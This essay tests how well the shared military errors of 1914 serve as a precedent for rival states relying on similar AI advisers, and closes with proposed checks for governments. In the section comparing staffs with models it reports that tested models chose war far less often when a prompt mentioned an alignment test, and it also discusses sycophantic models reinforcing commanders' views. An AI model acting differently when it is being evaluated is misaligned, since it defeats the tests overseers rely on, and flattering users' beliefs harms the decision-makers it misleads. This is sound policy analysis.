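- In November 2024 the company Scale AI released Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for military planning and for analysing adversaries.
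- In March 2025 Scale AI and its partners won the contract for Thunderforge, a system to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames. It was to go first to the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.
- In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for uses that included planning.

Britain has tried language models in military training and intelligence tools, and China has made AI in military planning a national priority, but much less is public about either. Contracts also show only what a government has bought, not which advice reached a minister or whether it changed a decision.

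American and Chinese officials would probably use models from their own countries, so the most relevant evidence is about models from different companies. These models often give the same wrong answers to factual questions but differ over escalation.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues warn that models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans, as the German General Staff did with its single war plan.

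People can correct some errors. Payne cites a simulated crisis between the United States and China in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts. On the Metaculus questions, human forecasters as a group were also much more accurate than any of the three models. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to the human forecasts. But his test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus also attracts unusually good forecasters, and a minister with a few hours to decide may depend much more on an AI adviser than they do.

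Human review is also less useful if the reviewers have the same biases as the model. Spiro suggests that models learned their biases from human writing. On questions from before ChatGPT, human forecasters were biased on much the same topics as the models. But this comparison covers only five topics, and the match disappeared in later questions.

Officials might ask a second model to check the first. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The overrating was worst when both models came from the same company.

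Asking the same model again is no safer. In the nuclear benchmark, a model's five answers all matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who noticed this might sensibly trust the advice less. But one who had already decided on a course of action could keep asking until the model recommended it, much as the German staff in 1912 set up a war game that was bound to support its plan.

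## How well 1914 serves as a precedent for shared AI advice

People who use 1914 to warn about rival states taking advice from similar AI models are relying on four claims:

1. The rival general staffs made the same mistake.
2. They made it because they reasoned from common material.
3. Sharing the mistake did harm beyond what each staff's error would have done alone.
4. AI advice resembles the staffs' advice in the ways that mattered.

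The claim about sharing gets the least attention because most of the literature is about a different question, whether the belief in attack was dangerous.

### The same mistake, from the same material

The rival general staffs made a common mistake about infantry attacks, but not about the length of the war. The continental rivals also all had plans for an immediate attack only from about a year before the war began, although their officers had preached the attack for longer. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) dates Russia's plan for an immediate double invasion to 1912, and France's Plan XVII replaced a counter-attacking scheme only in 1913–14.

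The general staffs thought alike partly because they studied the same books and battles, but civilians shared some of their assumptions too. Bülow, the former German chancellor, wrote that "one nation is the hammer and the other the anvil", and a writer in London's *Saturday Review* said of Britain and Germany that "one or the other will go". Van Evera points out that this thinking assumes that conquest is easy, since a state that can defend itself doesn't have to grow or die. The ideas that officers, ministers and journalists all drew on resemble a language model's training text more closely than a staff college's reading list does.

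But some of Germany's most damaging mistakes were its own, and shared textbooks don't explain them. Many Germans believed that other states would give in to a strong power or join it, when they tended to combine against it. Jagow, the foreign secretary, forecast that Britain would stay neutral, and as late as 3 August 1914 Moltke hoped for an understanding with Belgium.

Leaders also make some mistakes that don't come from their advisers. *Lessons of World War I* (Lebow, 2018) finds that the leaders of 1914 overestimated how constrained they were, how free others were and how well they could control risks. Rival governments could easily make the same mistakes even if they consulted completely different AI models.

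### When sharing a mistake makes war more likely

Sharing can actually reduce the danger. If two states' errors are linked, both are wrong more often, but both are right more often too. Let *h*₀, *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the chances that a crisis ends in war when neither side, exactly one side or both sides overrate attacking. Then

chance of war = *h*₀ × P(neither errs) + *h*₁ × P(exactly one errs) + *h*₂ × P(both err).

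Raising the correlation *r* takes probability away from "exactly one" and divides it equally between "neither" and "both". The chance of war therefore rises only if

*h*₂ − *h*₁ > *h*₁ − *h*₀.

This means the second side's mistake has to add more danger than the first side's did. The table uses made-up values, with each side wrong one time in five, *h*₀ = 2% and *h*₁ = 10%.

| Chance of war when both sides err (*h*₂) | Overall chance of war, *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 1 |
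| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 40% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

It is hard to tell which row is closer to Europe in 1914. Van Evera imagines what would have happened if all the leaders had recognized the power of defence. Germany could have let Russia's build-up run its course, armies might have manned their own trenches after mobilizing, and the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have stayed a minor disturbance. But this thought experiment corrects everyone at once, so even if he is right, it shows that the mistake mattered, not that sharing it did. Testing the effect of sharing it would require correcting one side at a time.

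If the Germans alone had understood how strong defence was, they would have had much less reason to invade France at once or to fear Russia's growing army. The war might well not have happened, even if French and Russian officers had been just as keen on attacking as they were.

If the French and Russians alone had understood, the German plan and the German fear of Russia would have remained, but Russia could have mobilized later or more narrowly. That would have made things harder for the Germans who wanted war, because they needed Russia to look like the aggressor. Moltke had insisted in 1913 that "the attack must be started by the Slavs", and Admiral von Müller summed up German policy in July 1914 as keeping quiet and "letting Russia put herself in the wrong". Still, a government set on war might have found another occasion.

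Germany's error therefore probably caused most of the damage in July, and its opponents' errors added to it. The claim about sharing requires that those errors added more than Germany's did, which nobody can show. The claim is stronger for the fighting that followed, when each army's failures made the other's plan look better.

For about twenty years, Germany's rivals reached a different answer without changing Schlieffen's mind. French plans from 1890 to 1909 called for a counter-attack, and Russia still had a defensive plan in 1910. But war plans were secret, and a German officer could easily put Russia's caution down to weakness. This also weakens the argument that sharing is dangerous because it leaves nobody to point out the mistake, since a rival's different opinion helps only those who can see it and take it seriously.

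### The crises that ended without a general war

Levy and Vasquez write in *The Outbreak of the First World War* that a good explanation of the war should also show why it did not start earlier. Europe had four serious crises in the decade before the war. The table draws mainly on Stevenson.

| Crisis | War plans at the time | Military consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Moroccan, 1905–06 | Germany would attack; France would counter-attack; Russia was recovering from defeat | A short burst of re-equipment in France and Germany |
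| Bosnian, 1908–09 | Much the same; Russia could not risk a war | Russia rearmed and reorganized its army in 1910 |
| Second Moroccan, 1911 | France was turning towards the attack; Russia's plan was defensive | Germany put its army ahead of its navy |
| Balkan, 1912–13 | Russia had just adopted an offensive plan; France was preparing one | New army laws in Austria-Hungary, Germany and France; Russian expansion |

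The German belief in attacking was in place throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the war began when it did. A belief shared by the rival staffs explains the timing better, since their plans came to match only shortly before the war. But Russia also recovered in those years, and the six great powers' military spending rose by about half between 1908 and 1913. Germany's fear of a stronger Russia could also explain the timing, without any reference to doctrine. The British military historian Howard (1984) thought the causes of the war were no more complex than those of earlier European wars, or of the war between Athens and Sparta.

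The winter of 1912–13 fits the shared-error account least well. By early 1913 European armies had nearly 750,000 more men under arms than normal in peacetime. Russia had kept back 350,000 conscripts who were due to go home. Officers already believed that a few days' delay mattered, yet governments kept their forces at this level for months and then stood down. The belief did not force them into war when they preferred to avoid it. Austria-Hungary and Germany chose differently in July 1914, although Stevenson thinks repeated alerts had by then accustomed leaders to the idea of war.

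He also describes an earlier arms race, from 1887 to 1893, that started similarly and ended in a fairly stable balance. France was planning defensively for much of that time, and the elder Moltke wanted to divide the German army between two fronts. Van Evera's theory would predict this outcome, but this is only one case.

### Doctrines that diverged, and shared ones that worked

Rivals with different doctrines also go to war. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He treats German armoured warfare and British air defence as successes, and the French army's reliance on the fortified Maginot Line as a great failure. The three countries' doctrines were quite different, and war came because Hitler wanted it.

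Different errors among rivals can also be dangerous. Germany defeated France in about six weeks in 1940, partly because the French had prepared for another kind of war. If one government's AI adviser detects a weakness that its rival's adviser does not, the first government may be tempted to attack. Giving every state a different model would therefore not remove the risk of war, and in some cases it could increase it.

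Shared doctrines that proved right are much harder to find in the literature. For example, the continental staffs all correctly believed that they needed trained reservists, railways and a permanent body of planners. An army without these would have been in serious trouble in August 1914. During the Cold War, both superpowers came to believe that a war between them would be suicidal. In the 1980s, American Heritage's *The 1914 Analogy* called this the essential difference from 1914. This shared belief very plausibly helped to keep the peace.

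The case of 1914 can show how shared advice goes wrong but not how often, because historians may be more likely to write about shared mistakes than shared successes. Suppose rival staffs share 100 beliefs, of which 80 are right, and historians cover ten of the 20 wrong ones but only four of the right ones. About 71% of the beliefs readers know about would then be wrong, compared with 20% of all the shared beliefs.

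### Staffs and models compared

How closely AI advice resembles the staffs' advice depends partly on how the two kinds of adviser work. The gradings below are rough.

| Feature | General staffs before 1914 | AI advisers | Compared with 1914 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of sources | Five great-power staffs with overlapping books and battles | A few leading companies with overlapping training text | Probably worse |
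| How fast an error spreads | Years, through teaching and regulations | Days, through a model update | Worse |
| Correcting a known error | Slow, because an army had to retrain its men | Often quick, for the model itself | Better |
| Careers and interests | Officers gained prestige and promotion from offensive plans | Models have no careers, but companies want contracts and satisfied users | Mixed |
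| Secrecy | Staffs hid plans from rivals and sometimes from their own ministers | Companies disclose little about training, but anyone can question a public model | Mixed |
| Room for dissent | A dissenter could lose his command | A user can ask for the opposite case at no personal risk to the adviser | Better |
| Testing before a crisis | Occasional war games and manoeuvres, without large-scale live fire | Thousands of trial questions | Better, within limits |

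The biggest advantage of AI advisers over the general staffs is that they can be tested repeatedly. Researchers can run far more prompts than any general staff could run war games. But these tests mainly show whether a model is consistent and agrees with other models, and they can't establish whether it is right about the next war. The models Chupilkin tested also became far less likely to choose war when the prompt mentioned an alignment test, so good test results may not carry over to real use.

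The 1914 precedent doesn't cover how quickly AI advice can change. French officers took about five years to turn towards all-out attack, which gave sceptics time to object. A company can change a model for all its users in a day, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. A government can avoid this by keeping an older version, but it then also keeps that version's mistakes.

Models also tend to agree with their users (sycophancy). Srivatsan (2026), in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, worries that this will strengthen whatever a commander already believes. If rival leaders think differently, sycophantic models will give them different advice, even if the models are identical. But if both leaders already think that moving first is vital, the models will agree with both. Before 1914, officers' professional interests mostly pushed them in the same direction, towards attacking.

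The German staff also had a power that AI advisers lack, because it had drawn up the only deployment plan and the army could not quickly improvise another. A minister can reject a model's recommendation much more easily, though it is less certain that ministers would. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect people's tendency to trust computer output (automation bias) to grow as models sound more human. They also describe how American companies have moved towards military work. In February 2025, for instance, Google removed its pledge not to design AI for weapons. A company that sells to defence ministries has some reason to play down its model's weaknesses, much as officers had reasons to play down the weaknesses of the attack.

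1914 is therefore only a partial precedent for shared AI advice. The best-supported part of the analogy is that similarly trained advisers could lead rival governments to the same wrong estimate. There is much less reason to expect AI advisers to become attached to a single plan, as the general staffs did, unless the people using them are already attached to one.

### How people have used 1914 before

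President Kennedy liked to ask colleagues what had caused the First World War. Allison (2014) writes in *Just How Likely Is Another World War?* that Kennedy changed several decisions during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis to avoid repeating the mistakes of 1914. This may be the best argument for using historical analogies, though nobody knows what would have happened if he hadn't thought of 1914.

Scholars who study analogies are less encouraging. The historian Ernest May argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that policy-makers tend to seize on the first parallel that comes to mind and seldom ask how it might mislead them. Yuen Foong Khong, in *Analogies at War* (1992), examined the American decisions in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Officials compared Vietnam with Korea, the Munich agreement of 1938 and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, and used these comparisons to decide what kind of problem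 they faced, what was at stake and which options would work. Khong found that they often chose a parallel because it looked similar on the surface, then kept it despite contrary evidence.

The historical parallel officials choose can largely determine the policy they favour. American Heritage contrasted 1914 with Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler. Officials who think of Munich tend to favour standing firm, and those who think of 1914 tend to favour slowing down. An AI adviser might have the same problem, because far more people have written about those two cases than about how the crisis of 1912–13 ended peacefully. Two rivals' models could both draw on the same famous example.

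In 1984 scholars mainly used 1914 to warn about nuclear strategy. Van Evera opposed "counterforce" strategies, which target the enemy's nuclear weapons to prevent retaliation. He preferred "assured destruction", in which each side can always retaliate and so neither gains by striking first. If one superpower could disarm the other, or believed it could, both would have reason to hurry in a crisis, as the staffs had in 1914. He counted missile defence as an offensive weapon because a country that could block retaliation could strike first more safely.

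A reviewer in The New York Review of Books drew a looser parallel, fearing that Soviet and American warning systems would set each other off, and wrote that this was "precisely what happened in Europe in 1914". "Precisely" is too strong, because political leaders in 1914 had to approve each major step and sometimes hesitated.

Gavin (2020) notes in *How Dangerous?* that no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and that arguably no real threat of thermonuclear war has arisen since the Cuban crisis. This is consistent with Van Evera's view, because neither superpower gained a reliable ability to disarm the other, but it gives his view little support. Sagan's point about allies also applies. The United States had promised to protect Western Europe, and a force suited only to retaliation for attacks on American cities made that promise harder to believe.

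Lieber raised a more basic objection to this kind of borrowing. Theorists had developed their ideas about offence and defence largely from 1914, then tested them with evidence from 1914. If they had misread the case, the test would repeat the mistake. Levy and Vasquez make the same point and quote the historian Paul Kennedy, who thought the war offered enough data to support "any a priori hypothesis" that a strategist might bring to it. The war could therefore seem to support a hypothesis about shared AI advice even if that hypothesis were false.

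If Lieber is right that German leaders knew roughly what kind of war they were starting, better advice would not have stopped them. The danger today would then be that a government hears an accurate warning from its AI adviser and goes to war anyway. But given Snyder's reply and the evidence on infantry attacks, there may still have been real misjudgment in 1914, so it remains a precedent for shared errors in AI advice, though a narrower one.

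Etel Solingen, a political scientist, adds in *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War* (2014) that careless analogies can make peace harder because governments act on them. Officials convinced that a rival's AI is recommending a first strike may decide to strike first themselves. Jervis wrote in his introduction to an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of 1914 that scholars still can't tell leaders what they should have done to avoid the war.

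### Who connects 1914 with military AI

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* draws the most direct link between 1914 and AI. It argues that wars often start when an aggressor thinks a new technology will bring a quick and easy victory. Its main example is Germany in 1914, which railways and industry had made overconfident. Later examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union after his success in France, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. AI might tempt a government in the same way, for instance by seeming to offer a fast way to kill or cut off the enemy's leaders.

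The warning is sensible, but its account of Germany is too simple, since Moltke doubted that victory would be quick. It is also about one side's overconfidence in its weapons. The same is broadly true of CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), an earlier attempt to apply offence-defence thinking to AI uses such as drone swarms.

Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval officer, describes a loop in AI advice in which planners build their assumptions into a system, the system learns from data that reflect those assumptions, and busy commanders accept the answers that fit them. The system may still generate unlikely scenarios, but staff put them in an annex that nobody senior reads.

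Srivatsan draws his evidence from the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran. He reports that American systems suggested about 42 targets an hour, or one every 86 seconds, which leaves little time for thought. He also says that planning tools rated Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz as unlikely. Outsiders can't easily check what those tools produced or how much weight commanders gave it. The process he describes resembles that of Schlieffen's staff, whose doubts dropped out of later drafts. But he considers only one side's AI and does not discuss 1914.

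Steven Miller, who now writes with Toni Erskine about AI and decisions to go to war, earlier edited a collection of the *International Security* articles on 1914. In his introduction, as quoted by the bookseller Powell's, he wrote that the disaster "continues to haunt the contemporary security debate".

Together, these writers provide the material for comparing rival general staffs with rival states that have similar AI advisers, but none of them makes the full comparison. If someone has made it at length, that work is not well known.

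### Checks for governments that use AI advisers

The case of 1914 suggests several inexpensive checks, though nobody has shown that they would work in a real crisis.

Officials could start by asking what they would lose by waiting a day. The adviser should answer in terms they can examine, such as territory, troops or the chance of winning, and explain whether the loss would be permanent. Joffre's estimate in miles was useful because ministers could have checked it against a map. An adviser should also repeat the estimate assuming that defence is twice as strong. If the answer changes completely, the urgency comes from a judgment about fighting, which railway timetables and missile flight times cannot prove.

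Asking the model the same question from the enemy's side would also help. If it gives each country a 70% chance of winning when both attack at once, at least one estimate must be too high, because the two add up to 140%. Officers before 1914 made this error about morale, when each army expected to have the stronger will. A model may also give either country a 70% chance if it moves first and 30% if it moves second. Those figures are consistent, but they imply that moving first raises a country's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, and officials should know this before they read the model's recommendation.

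Srivatsan recommends running independent systems with different starting assumptions and bringing in humans when the systems disagree. He would treat agreement on a high-risk strike as grounds for more confidence, though he warns that agreement between systems with the same training isn't independent confirmation. Governments could test several models on old questions with known answers, measure how strongly their errors correlate, and give their agreement less weight when the correlation is higher. By the formula for correlated opinions, three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Human analysts should write down their own estimates before they see any model's answer, or their agreement will also be weaker evidence.

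Planners should decide in advance what would change their minds. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommend "Alexander's question", named after a doctor who asked what new evidence would make the American government revise its 1976 plan for mass vaccination against swine flu. Srivatsan similarly wants commanders to name observable conditions that would invalidate a plan, and a designated officer to certify that the commanders have considered the case against it. If officers had named such conditions before the assault on Port Arthur, they would have found its failure harder to explain away.

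A government also needs to prepare a second plan before a crisis. Officials in Berlin had none in 1914, so they could not have followed even excellent advice to stay on the defensive in the west. An AI adviser could help draft and update such plans with little effort, but the armed forces would still have to practise them.

Rivals could take some of these steps together. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites Cold War confidence-building measures as a guide to reducing the risks of military AI. Governments might, for example, test their own models on the same invented crises and compare the results. If both models predicted that a two-day lead would decide the war, each side would learn that the other was getting the same alarming advice. But the governments would have to avoid training their models towards an agreed set of answers, because that would make the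 models' remaining errors more alike.
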